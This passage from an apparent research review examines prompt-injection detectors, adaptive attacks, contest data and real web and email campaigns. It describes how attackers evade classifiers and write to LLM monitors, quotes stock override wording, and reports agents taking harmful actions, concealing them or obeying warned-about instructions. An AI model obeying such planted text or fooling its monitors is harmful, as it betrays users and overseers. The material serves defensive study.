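Both methods can mistake a legitimate instruction for an attack. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a classifier with three categories. If the user asks how to order at a café, "We open at nine" contains no instruction, "Ring for service" is an instruction that supports the task, and "Water the plants" is one that conflicts with it. The classifier uses the attention between every token of the outside text and every token of the user's request, across all heads and layers. Its better version processes each pair of tokens separately before averaging, which preserves more detail.

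The researchers tested the detectors on tool outputs that GPT-4o had written for simulated agents in eight fields, including coding and shopping. Half of the outputs contained a conflicting instruction, a quarter a helpful one, and a quarter none. For each field, they trained the detectors on eight agents and tested them on two others. The table gives averages over the eight fields, with the range in brackets:

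| Detector | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| TaskTracker | 76% (61–90%) | 20% (1–37%) |
| Attention Tracker | 86% (51–99%) | 9% (1–15%) |
| Separate text classifier, same training data | 95% (83–100%) | 1% (0–3%) |
| AlignSentinel, better version | over 99% (99–100%) | under 1% |

A separate text classifier beat both older methods that use internal signals, so those signals did not guarantee better results. The test favoured AlignSentinel, because its developers built the benchmark around the three categories it learns. In another comparison, using three underlying models, AlignSentinel's average detection rate was 97% to 98%, with 1% false alarms. The main benchmark contained ordinary language and no encoded instructions, so these rates do not apply to Base64 or invisible characters.

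### Signals that do not change the action

A model's activations can contain strong evidence of an injection even while the model obeys it. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained simple probes on eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. Each probe used the activations just before the model began its reply to predict whether the latest tool result contained an injection. The label depended only on whether an injection was present, not on what the model did next.

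The probes scored an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979 on AgentDojo tasks with attacks, agent instructions and settings that were absent from their training data. AUROC is the chance that a random case with an injection scores higher than a random case without one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

A detection rate depends on the threshold, so AUROC alone does not determine it. For example, if the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.977 would catch about 69% of injections at a 1% false alarm rate, or 88% at 5%. The real scores may be distributed differently, and Dong and colleagues do not report these rates in their main results.

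The researchers call the difference between signal and behaviour a knowledge–action gap. They examined the written reasoning of models that had read an injection and found two common failures. Either the reasoning never mentioned the risk, or it mentioned the risk but the model followed the injection anyway. When the reasoning contained an effective defence, the attack failed 92.9% of the time.

When the probe's score exceeded 0.5, the system inserted a short warning about resisting injections at the start of the model's reasoning. On the hardest AgentDojo attacks, this reduced the success rate against Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%. The model completed 69% of its ordinary tasks with this defence, 66% without it, and 54% when the system always inserted the warning. The probe evidently did not flag most harmless cases, because otherwise the defence would have reduced task completion about as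 much as the constant warning did.

The main tests included Chinese but no encoded text. A Qwen3-8B probe trained on English tasks scored 0.940 on Chinese ones, so it had learned more than typical English attack wording. But Qwen3-8B reads Chinese well, so the result may not extend to encoded text. If a model cannot decode a string, its activations may reflect only that the string is unusual.

### The model as its own detector

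The main argument for using the agent's model as a detector is that a copy with the same text and tools can decode whatever the agent can. A smaller monitor may not. In Guey's study, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered the code from most of the ROT13 messages and the other three models from very few, so a monitor built on one of those three might not understand an instruction that Sol could follow. AgentWatcher's monitor is smaller than the models that failed to decode most of the encodings in *Unread or Unenforced?*

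A model's tools, as well as its size, affect whether it follows hidden instructions. In Graves's experiment, GPT-5.2 almost never complied with invisible requests until it had a code tool. A monitor running the same model without that tool could miss an instruction that the agent can decode. Giving the monitor the tool would address this, but it would make the monitor slower and expose another model that can run code to hostile text.

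The main argument against using a model for detection is that the text under inspection can influence it. A monitor reads that text in the same token stream as its own instructions, so an attacker can write to the monitor as well as to the agent. When Wang and colleagues added text addressed to AgentWatcher's monitor, attacks on a code-completion task succeeded 3% to 9% of the time, still well below the rate without a defence. The text also determines the activations and attention weights that probes and attention-based detectors examine, although these detectors don't write a verdict that an attacker could manipulate.

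If an injection takes over a monitor that has no tools, the monitor may return a false verdict, but it cannot send emails or turn on the sprinklers. A false verdict is still dangerous if the system treats it as permission to act, so the agent should keep its other restrictions even after the monitor clears a page.

A copy of the agent's model, used as a detector, may also share the agent's mistakes. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the detector missed about a quarter of the injections that the same model followed as an agent. Text that resembles part of the assignment, like Howard's sixth problem, seems especially likely to get past the detector, because decoding it perfectly does not show whether the user wanted the agent to act on it.

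## Tests in which attackers adapt to the detector

Most experiments test detectors on attacks that researchers chose beforehand. Outside the laboratory, an attacker can find out which detector is in place, see what it blocks and write a different attack. Defences usually do much worse against these adaptive attackers than against a fixed set of attacks.

### Why a fixed test set overstates protection

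Suppose a filter decodes Base64 perfectly and catches every instruction in a test set of 100, all encoded in Base64. An attacker who notices that Base64 never gets through will stop using it, so the 100% detection rate won't apply to the attacks the filter faces later.

An attacker can also keep trying. If a detector misses 1% of attempts at random, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. This is a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent. A hundred near-copies of the same attempt may all fail, and an attacker who learns from each failure may succeed much sooner.

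Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, point out that public collections of injections are small and developers often use them to design their defences. A defence can then learn the examples without learning to recognise injections in general. Malware classifiers had the same problem, and Aghakhani and colleagues got nearly every altered program past one. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

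Some recent evaluations still use only fixed attacks. *PIDS-Bench*, from September 2026, assumes an attacker who gets no feedback from the detector. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to resist injections, also limits its claims to fixed attacks. It reports that an adaptive attack program made no progress against most of the defended models, but does not present this as evidence of robustness. That caution is justified because the program may have failed for reasons unrelated to the defence.

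### The LLMail-Inject contest

Abdelnabi and colleagues ran LLMail-Inject in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, and 839 participants submitted 461,640 emails. To succeed, an email had to reach the simulated assistant, get past the defence, and make the assistant send a specified message to a specified address.

At the easier levels, the user asked for a summary of the latest two or ten emails, which always included the attacker's. At the harder levels, the assistant searched the mailbox for emails relevant to the user's question, so the search also had to return the attacker's email. The hardest level required the assistant to copy a profit forecast from another email into the message.

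The contest used five defences:

- **Spotlighting** marks the emails so that the assistant's model can tell them from its instructions. It does not detect anything.
- **Prompt Shield** is Microsoft's text classifier for injections.
- **TaskTracker** looks for changes in a model's activations.
- **The LLM judge** is a language model that the organisers prompted to flag injections.
- **The full stack** combines the other four.

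The organisers set the detectors to keep false alarms below 5%. They told participants how each defence worked and, after every submission, which steps had succeeded. Participants could not see the assistant's replies or its standing instructions.

In the first phase, about 3,000 of 371,000 submissions succeeded, or less than 1%. That rate depends partly on how often people retried, so the organisers also counted the share of teams that eventually beat each defence. The table gives this share for the hardest level, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant's model. The last column covers all four levels and gives the average number of submissions that successful teams made before their first success:

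| Defence | Teams that eventually succeeded | Submissions before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 53% | Not reported |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 |
| Full stack | 17% | Not reported |

The number of submissions varied widely between teams. The averages also leave out teams that never succeeded, so they understate how hard the defences were to beat.

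The LLM judge had a high detection rate but was still beaten often. The organisers ran it on 25,323 first-phase emails that had made the assistant call its sending tool, and it caught 99.4% of them, though many of those emails were aimed at other defences. It missed about 150, and a team needed only one to beat a level. Nearly a third of the teams that attempted the hardest level against the judge eventually found one.

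For the second phase, the organisers updated the classifier, gave TaskTracker newer models, refined the judge's prompt, and blocked first-phase attacks and paraphrases of them. No submission then beat the full stack when GPT-4o-mini was the assistant's model, though the second phase drew a quarter as many submissions as the first. The organisers made all the changes at once, so the contest does not show which helped most.

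The contest's attacks also exposed weaknesses that benchmarks had missed. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed them on models released later. GPT-5, set to reason at length, made an unauthorised tool call in 23% of cases, compared with at most 0.2% on the agent benchmarks in an earlier study. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, made unauthorised calls in 32% of cases, compared with less than 5% on existing benchmarks.

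### What attackers write and what benchmarks contain

Damianakis and Psounis used their PIAtlas taxonomy to compare the contest's attacks with those in benchmarks. They labelled 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks and a random sample of 4,000 templates from the contest's first phase. A template is the reusable part of an attack, without the particular request it carries.

The language model Claude Opus 5.5 assigned the labels. For each template, it chose every category that applied and quoted the words that justified the choice. The columns below therefore add up to more than 100%:

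| How the attack works | Benchmark templates | Contest templates |
|---|---|---|
| Giving or changing instructions | 99% | 99% |
| Imitating the format of a trusted source | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 69% |
| Social pressure or a pretext | 29% | 67% |
| Role play or an invented situation | 14% | 4% |
| Demands about the form of the reply | 8% | 12% |

To check the model's labels, one of the researchers labelled 300 templates without seeing the model's choices or the templates' sources. The researcher's labels matched the model's with a score of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. Because only one person labelled the templates, the check does not measure whether two people would agree.

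PIAtlas counts translation, splitting, added noise and plain rewording as obfuscation, so the 69% does not mean that most attackers used Base64 or invisible characters. For example, "Give the plants some water" could count as obfuscation if it replaced a plainer command.

The 5% also depends on which benchmarks went into the pool. ASB supplied 2,000 of the 4,663 templates, and almost none of those contain obfuscation. Without ASB, the share would be about 9%, still far below 69%, so a good score on these benchmarks is weak evidence of performance against obfuscated attacks. InjecAgent, for example, has no obfuscated templates.

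The comparison counts attempts, and the labelled sample includes both successful and failed ones. Only about 2% of distinct submissions across LLMail-Inject and an earlier contest achieved their aim. Participants may have used obfuscation so often because it worked, or because the detectors kept blocking them and they were trying everything. In the benchmarks, all but four of the 252 obfuscated templates also used another method, so even a successful attack would not show that the obfuscation was responsible.

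Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that the finding comes from a single contest and needs to be repeated elsewhere. It does show that people facing live defences write different attacks from those in the benchmarks.

### Detectors against persistent attackers

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences in October 2025, choosing the attack they thought most likely to work against each. Four of the defences were detectors that screen text. An automated search succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. A separate competition with more than 500 participants produced 123 successful injections against detectors even under the strictest setting.

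Many of the successful texts were plausible, plainly worded requests with no obvious harm and no clear attempt to override the user. They contained nothing to decode, so a better decoder would not have caught them. Nasr and colleagues argue that detectors could not flag such texts, especially out of context, without also flagging many more innocent ones.

These success rates come from a search that received each detector's verdict and confidence score and could use them to improve its next attempt, so they do not estimate how often an ordinary attacker's email would get through. Nasr and colleagues also gave the search ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much effort that would take. They still consider detectors useful within limits, because detectors are easy to deploy and they block some unsophisticated or opportunistic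 attacks.

Another defence in the study, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON attributes the call to the outside text. The search succeeded 95% of the time when given full details of MELON's design, and still succeeded 76% of the time when given no information about it.

Nasr and colleagues also found that combining several detectors did not stop their attacks. In LLMail-Inject, however, the strongest defence was the full stack, which combined a text classifier, a language model's judgement and a model's internal activations. The kinds of detector may explain part of the difference. Three of the four that Nasr and colleagues tested were small text classifiers with similar designs, so they probably shared weaknesses. The LLMail-Inject participants also had no confidence scores to guide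 their attacks.

An attacker with much less information can still do well. In a test by Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, the attack program learned only whether an injection had worked, and it had just six rounds of revision for each target. Success meant that the agent, here based on GPT-4o-mini, carried out the attacker's task:

| Filter | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack |
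|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI's detector | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

The adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence, and all three filters reduced that rate substantially. PIGuard cut it by nearly half, and Protect AI's detector cut it by about 70%. But these two also removed innocent text that the agents needed, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed by a quarter to a half.

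The choice of agent model can make a detector look better than it is. When Ma and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any detector would appear to work almost perfectly against that attack.

The filters did worst when users let the contents of documents determine what the agent should do. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, an injected item can look like one more piece of data. On requests like this, adaptive attacks succeeded 54% of the time despite PIGuard, compared with 17% on requests that specified the action and all its details.

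Three systems that limit what an agent may do, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, kept attack success rates at or below 11% for every type of request. DRIFT also uses a language model to check whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. Adapting the attacks to DRIFT raised their success rate from 2.6% to 6.4%. DRIFT lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed by 18 percentage points, while Progent and ROPE each lowered it by at most seven.

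*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports an even wider gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that did very well against fixed attacks, including PIGuard and MELON. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the fixed attacks covered 420 cases and the adaptive ones covered only a subset of 40 vulnerable cases.

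### Attacks on agents without a separate detector

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that tested whether models themselves resist injections. Participants had to make an agent take a harmful action and conceal the attack in its final reply to the user. The injected text itself did not have to be hidden.

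The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped to analyse the data, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that participants succeeded against every model at least once and that more capable models were not consistently safer.

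Successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, so participants did not run out of attacks that worked. But in about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, they succeeded in only 13 of 37 scenarios.

An agent's final reply sometimes did not fully conceal the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the competition's criteria for concealment in about 53% of those. Claude Opus 4.5's reply met the criteria in 24% of the attempts in which it took the harmful action. A reply that did not meet them did not necessarily warn the user, but it may have contained a clue that a monitor could use.

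Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they needed to cause. An attacker who plants text on a web page usually has neither piece of information.

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues tested newer agents using injections collected from real web pages. They gave an attack program up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks, starting with the original injection and revising it after each failure. The table gives the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded for four of the seven agents, with the adapted attacks also split by aim:

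| Agent | Original injection | Adapted injection | Adapted, aim to change the answer | Adapted, aim to change files or other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 31% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% | 81% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 93% | 97% | 84% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95% | 97% | 91% |

Both studies find that the choice of model matters a great deal. Their success rates look very different, but much of the difference arises because Dziemian and colleagues count each attempt, while Chen and colleagues count a task as lost if any of 64 attempts succeeds. If the attempts were independent, a 5% chance of success per attempt would mean losing about 96% of tasks, and a 0.6% chance would mean losing about 32%. The higher rates for adapted injections therefore reflect the number of attempts as well as better wording.

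The seven agents did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which Chen and colleagues tested only against unadapted injections. Newer models may resist attacks better. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from their competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. However, nobody adapted the attacks to Gemini 3 Pro.

### Whether defenders or attackers are gaining

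These studies do not add up to a trend, because they differ in models, goals, feedback and effort. LLMail-Inject allows a better comparison, because Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran the same detectors on attacks from both phases. They used only emails that had made the assistant call its sending tool, and the detectors raised no false alarms on a set of innocent synthetic emails:

| Detector | Detection rate, first-phase attacks | Detection rate, second-phase attacks |
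|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, original | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Text classifier, updated | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

Both versions of the text classifier caught a smaller share of the later attacks than of the earlier ones, so participants had moved to wording that text classifiers handle badly. The organisers encouraged this by blocking first-phase attacks and their paraphrases. TaskTracker, which measures an email's effect on a model, caught a larger share of the later attacks. Those emails may have looked more like ordinary correspondence while still drawing the model away from its task.

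Defenders have also made progress against altered characters. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) found that injections with altered characters evaded Protect AI's first detector 77% of the time on average, and its second 20% of the time. But Protect AI's detector was one of the three that Nasr and colleagues beat more than 90% of the time.

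This evidence shows more clearly that attacks are changing form than that attackers or defenders are winning. Detectors are getting better at recognising familiar disguises, while determined attackers can succeed with requests that look like normal work. The evidence for this shift is limited because no study has followed the same attackers over several years, and the PIAtlas comparison does not separate rewording from encoding.

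Defenders can also gain by making attacks take more effort. Teams that beat the LLM judge in LLMail-Inject needed nearly six times as many submissions on average as teams that beat the text classifier. That is a serious obstacle for someone writing emails by hand, and each blocked email gives the defender another chance to notice the attack. It is less of an obstacle for a program that revises its own text and can test it on a private copy of the detector, where the defender doesn't see the failures.

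## Measurements of the web and email, and disclosed incidents

Laboratory tests use instructions that researchers wrote or collected. Real web pages and emails show what instructions people plant in practice, but any count includes only those that somebody found.

### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (named servers). They searched for 3,963 fixed phrases because trained detectors would have cost too much to run at this scale. To create the phrases, they started from known wording such as "ignore previous instructions" and substituted other verbs and nouns.

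The search produced 27,860 matches, many of them in tutorials, news articles and code samples that only quoted an injection. After two reviewers sorted the matches, 12,075 instructions remained, on 9,676 pages. Another 3,312 came from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet, for a total of 15,387. The instructions from Censys and Shodan don't help estimate how common injections are, because the researchers used those search engines only to look up the phrases.

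The reviewers accepted every match in an HTTP header, the technical information that a server sends with a page. This rule is reasonable, since headers rarely contain tutorials, but it accounts for about half of the confirmed cases.

The researchers counted instructions in headers, comments and metadata as hidden without opening the pages, because browsers do not display these parts. For the roughly 3,200 pages with instructions in ordinary HTML elements, they used a browser in January 2026 to check what a visitor would see:

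| Where the instruction was | Instructions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Parts that browsers do not display, such as headers, comments and metadata | 10,779 | 70% |
| On the page, but concealed | 2,703 | 18% |
| On the page and visible | 236 | 2% |
| Gone by January 2026 | 1,583 | 10% |
| Page did not load | 86 | 1% |

The most common ways to hide text on the page were to colour it to blend into the background, cover it with other elements, or position it outside the visible area. Many authors combined several of these methods.

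The instructions were also repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues sorted them into 363 templates, and 54 of these covered 95% of all cases. The most common template, an instruction to return random numbers, accounted for 3,504 cases. Another, a request for a story on some topic, appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. The 9,676 affected pages in Common Crawl belonged to 285 hosts, so the page count depends heavily on how many pages a few sites have.

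Many of the instructions had been online for a long time. Among the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time.

### Site owners and their reasons

In Common Crawl, site operators had placed 81% of the instructions themselves. People who supply content to a platform, such as employers posting job advertisements, had placed 18%, and users had left the remaining 2% in comments and forum posts. The researchers inferred the purpose of each instruction from its wording, and some instructions had more than one:

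| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Identifying AI bots | 3,096 |
| Overriding instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Obtaining secrets or a system's standing orders | 13 |

Many owners were apparently defending their sites against automated copying. One instruction tells the model to print the word "cabbage" five million times, which would be a nuisance to a company collecting training data. Another tells any AI that writes a job application to begin with "I AM A BOT", so that the employer can spot automated applicants. An agent's user may not want it to obey either instruction, but neither is meant to steal from the user.

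Only 157 instructions contained system commands, such as an order to delete files or database tables. A detector's score on this collection would therefore mostly measure how well it recognises protests, pranks and bot traps. A detector could score very well while missing the few instructions that could cause serious harm.

### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 different instructions from the collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials. The researchers checked each reply by hand:

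| Form of the page | Model obeyed | Model failed to give a usable reply |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Models with up to 8 billion parameters obeyed the instructions 8% of the time when they received plain text, the highest rate for any group. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that structure helps a model because the structure can show that an instruction sits in a comment or an invisible element. In plain text, the same instruction looks like part of the article.

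Failed trials complicate this comparison because HTML and full server responses were often too long for a model to process, and a model that gives no usable reply can't obey. Excluding these trials raises the rate for HTML only to about 1.4%, so failures alone don't seem to explain the gap. But this correction doesn't account for the fact that small models, which obeyed most often, also failed most often on long inputs. The snapshot is a better comparison with plain text because it rarely caused failures, and its rate was also 1.1%.

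The models pointed out the injection in about 16% of trials, ranging from 5% for the small models to 25% for the two closed ones, including GPT-5.4. Nobody had asked them to look for injections, so these rates don't measure how well they would detect them as dedicated monitors. In six trials, a model warned about the instruction and followed it anyway.

The trials measured only whether an instruction changed a summary. The models had no tools, so the trials did not measure how often an agent would send an email or make a payment.

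### Encoded instructions in a phrase search

A search for English phrases cannot count encoded instructions, because none of the 3,963 phrases would match text in Base64 or text with invisible characters between its letters. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their search may miss obfuscated instructions, non-English instructions and instructions inside images, and they describe their count as a lower bound.

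The count therefore offers no evidence that encoded instructions are rare. It could not have found many of them however common they were.

Counting the encoded instructions on the web would require a search that decodes every suspicious string and checks whether the result is a command. Sampling pages at random would reduce the work, but the sample would still have to be large. If one page in a million contained an encoded instruction, researchers would have to examine about three million random pages to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and their decoder would have to recognise it.

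Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, shows in *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) that obfuscated injections exist on the web. Khodayari and colleagues note that Unit 42 described such cases from the company's own internet data but did not estimate how common they are.

### Why most alarms would be false

When injections are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Let d be its detection rate, f its false alarm rate and p the share of pages that contain an injection. The share of its flags that are correct is

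d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

In Common Crawl, 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages were affected, or about one in 124,000. If a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate read every page, it would flag 9,579 of the affected pages and about 12 million unaffected ones, so only about one flag in 1,250 would be correct.

An agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would encounter an affected page about once every four months, and the detector would raise about ten false alarms a day.

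The true number of affected pages is higher than 9,676 because the search missed some. If it were ten times as high, about one flag in 126 would be correct. At the measured share of affected pages, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about eight innocent pages in a million for half of its flags to be correct. PhantomLint's false alarm rate on conference papers, about 0.09%, was very low for this field, but the same rate on 1.2 billion pages would mean about 1.1 million false alarms.

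A cheap first filter changes the calculation by removing most innocent pages before the detector reads them. The phrase search reduced the 1.2 billion pages to 20,350, of which 9,676 really contained an injection. The table applies the same imaginary detector to both sets. The last row assumes a higher false alarm rate:

| Pages the detector reads | False alarm rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
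|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1.2 billion | 1% | 9,579 | 12 million | 0.08% |
| The 20,350 with a listed phrase | 1% | 9,579 | 107 | 99% |
| The 20,350 with a listed phrase | 20% | 9,579 | 2,135 | 82% |

The last row may be more realistic for the filtered pages. The innocent pages left after a phrase search are those that quote or discuss injections, which are the hardest for detectors to distinguish from real attacks. The system also can't catch anything the phrase search misses, such as a page that contains only an encoded instruction, because the detector never reads it.

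The share of flags that are correct depends just as much on which pages the detector scans. Khodayari and colleagues found lower injection rates among the 10,000 most popular websites and much higher rates among those ranked below 100,000th. Job listings and shopping sites had elevated rates even among popular sites. If an agent worked on a set of sites where one page in 1,000 held an injection, about 9% of the detector's flags would be correct, over 100 times the share in the whole archive. A company could also inspect hosts instead of pages, because the affected pages in Common Crawl belonged to so few hosts that one decision could often settle dozens of flags.

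### Google's 32% rise

*AI threats in the wild*, which Google published in April 2026, describes a similar search of Common Crawl. Google first searched for popular injection phrases, then used its Gemini model to check whether the text fitted the rest of the page, and then had people review the results. Most matches from the phrase search were harmless, largely because researchers and teachers often quote injections.

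Google repeated the search on several editions of the archive and found 32% more cases in its malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025. This category covers attempts to steal data or damage a user's computer. It excludes pranks, search engine promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away, such as a link to a page that never finishes loading.

Google published the 32% rise without the number of cases, so it could be an increase from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Khodayari and colleagues found few instructions of this type, and most of their cases came from a small number of templates. If Google's numbers were also small, one person copying an instruction to a few more pages could account for much of the rise. The two dates Google compared are also only three months apart.

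The malicious instructions that Google found were simple. Many seemed to come from individual site owners trying things out, and Google saw little sign of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint also found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint did find the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tooling.

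Google's search of Common Crawl has the same limitations as the larger study. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, and searching for a list of phrases misses instructions that are worded differently. A website can also show an instruction only to AI agents and send the archive's crawler a page without it.

### Hidden text in email

Researchers can't search the world's email as they can search Common Crawl, so most public evidence about email attacks comes from companies that sell email security. These companies see a lot of real email, but they choose which cases to publish, and publicizing alarming attacks that their products stopped helps them sell those products. Their statements that attacks are rare deserve more weight because they go against the companies' commercial interest.

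Bertiger and Wescott of the email security company Sublime Security reported in May 2026 that injections of the "ignore previous instructions" type made up less than 1% of what they saw, and that attacks on agents that manage mailboxes were mostly demonstrations. They much more often saw scammers hide harmless filler text to make a dangerous email look innocent to an automated scanner. One fake notice about cloud storage contained an Adidas newsletter in type of size zero. Another email contained a passage from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background. Wescott told IT Brew that the attackers were seeing what they could get away with.

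The filler attacks a detector by shifting the message's statistics, much as malware authors add content from harmless programs. It contains no command, so it is not an injected instruction in the usual sense. Sublime's system still flagged both emails. In the fake storage notice, the warning signs included suspicious links, urgent language and a first-time sender. In the other email, the system identified the irrelevant story as an attempt to evade spam filters.

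Some emails contain text aimed at AI-based scanners. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* reports that a fake Booking.com invoice in September 2025 contained hidden instructions for a language model to classify the message as benign. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, describe a later phishing campaign that Sublime caught. Far below the visible message, each email contained text that imitated a browser's notes to its AI assistant, including a first-person statement that the assistant ignores embedded instructions.

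Scholten and Filar interpret this text as an attempt to mislead AI scanners, although they say part of it might also serve to track the emails. The scammer may instead have written the email with a browser assistant and pasted in some of its internal text by mistake. The emails also had a deceptive link, an unfamiliar sender and a fake conversation thread, so Sublime's system did not depend on recognising the injection.

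### An invoice with an instruction for the agent

The clearest public example of an encoded instruction aimed at an email agent is a case that Sublime Security published on October 26, 2026, summarised in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026). The emails posed as messages from a company's chief executive or co-founder and asked its financial controller to pay an invoice of about $88,000. They also contained an instruction in invisible Unicode characters, placed inside text that was too small and pale to see. The instruction told an AI agent to forward the email and its attachment to what looked like the company's own accounts-payable address.

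The instruction was short and resembled ordinary office work. An agent that forwarded the invoice internally would have made it look more trustworthy to the next reader.

Sublime's detectors found the invisible characters and the hidden text, along with signs of ordinary invoice fraud. The company also gave the email to several models. Some omitted the hidden instruction, some included it in their summary, and some flagged it and recommended reporting the message. These were Sublime's own tests, and Trent reports no case of a customer's agent forwarding the invoice.

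*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a case that Barracuda, another email security company, published on October 7. The email carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader and a hidden instruction for the reader's AI assistant. If the assistant followed the instruction, its summary would present the email as legitimate or urgent. The sender and recipient addresses were identical, and the message came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters that rely on reputation.

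Barracuda listed HTML comments, invisible styling, Base64 and zero-width characters as common ways of hiding such instructions. It did not say how often each was used relative to the others or how large the campaign was. It described what an assistant might do after reading the email, which is not evidence that any assistant did so.

Darktrace, which sells email security, reported in its French-language post *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) that prompt injection had a handful of confirmed victims as of May. The actual number could be higher, since a company that pays a false invoice may never learn that an invisible instruction caused an agent to forward it.

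### Invisible characters without a prompt

Microsoft (2026) looked for hidden instructions in email by searching for invisible tag characters, the kind used in the October invoices. The first version of the search also matched the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same characters. After Microsoft excluded these, the search unexpectedly found mostly finance-themed phishing, in which the invisible characters helped the messages get past spam filters.

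In one spam campaign, the senders split words such as "funding" so that filters searching for those words would miss them. At its height, the campaign sent millions of messages every weekday, according to The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word ‘funding’ in spam*.

Microsoft's search helped catch phishing, but it would have been a poor way to count prompt injections. Anyone who treated invisible characters as hidden instructions would have reported millions of attacks on AI systems in a single day. To count instructions, an analyst has to decode the characters and read the result.

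### Two fake websites

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises two web campaigns that the security company Zscaler described in July 2026. In the first, a website imitated a software library's documentation and included instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency to fix an error. In the second, a website imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included instructions for agents to treat the fake site as the authoritative one.

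The attackers placed the instructions off-screen or in metadata that browsers do not display. They also manipulated search engines to make their pages rank highly. An agent that follows search results may therefore encounter these pages far more often than would be expected from their share of a web archive.

Zscaler built its own agent and ran it on both sites with 26 different models. Four models made the fraudulent payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. On the second site, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the imitation of DeBank as legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with. No model did so when it also had the real DeBank site.

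The figure of four out of 26 is a share of models, so it doesn't give the success rate per visit. It also depends on Zscaler's agent, which had the means to pay. Another company's agent might ask its user before paying. The test shows that the instructions could work, but not that anyone lost money to them.

### Thirteen disclosed incidents

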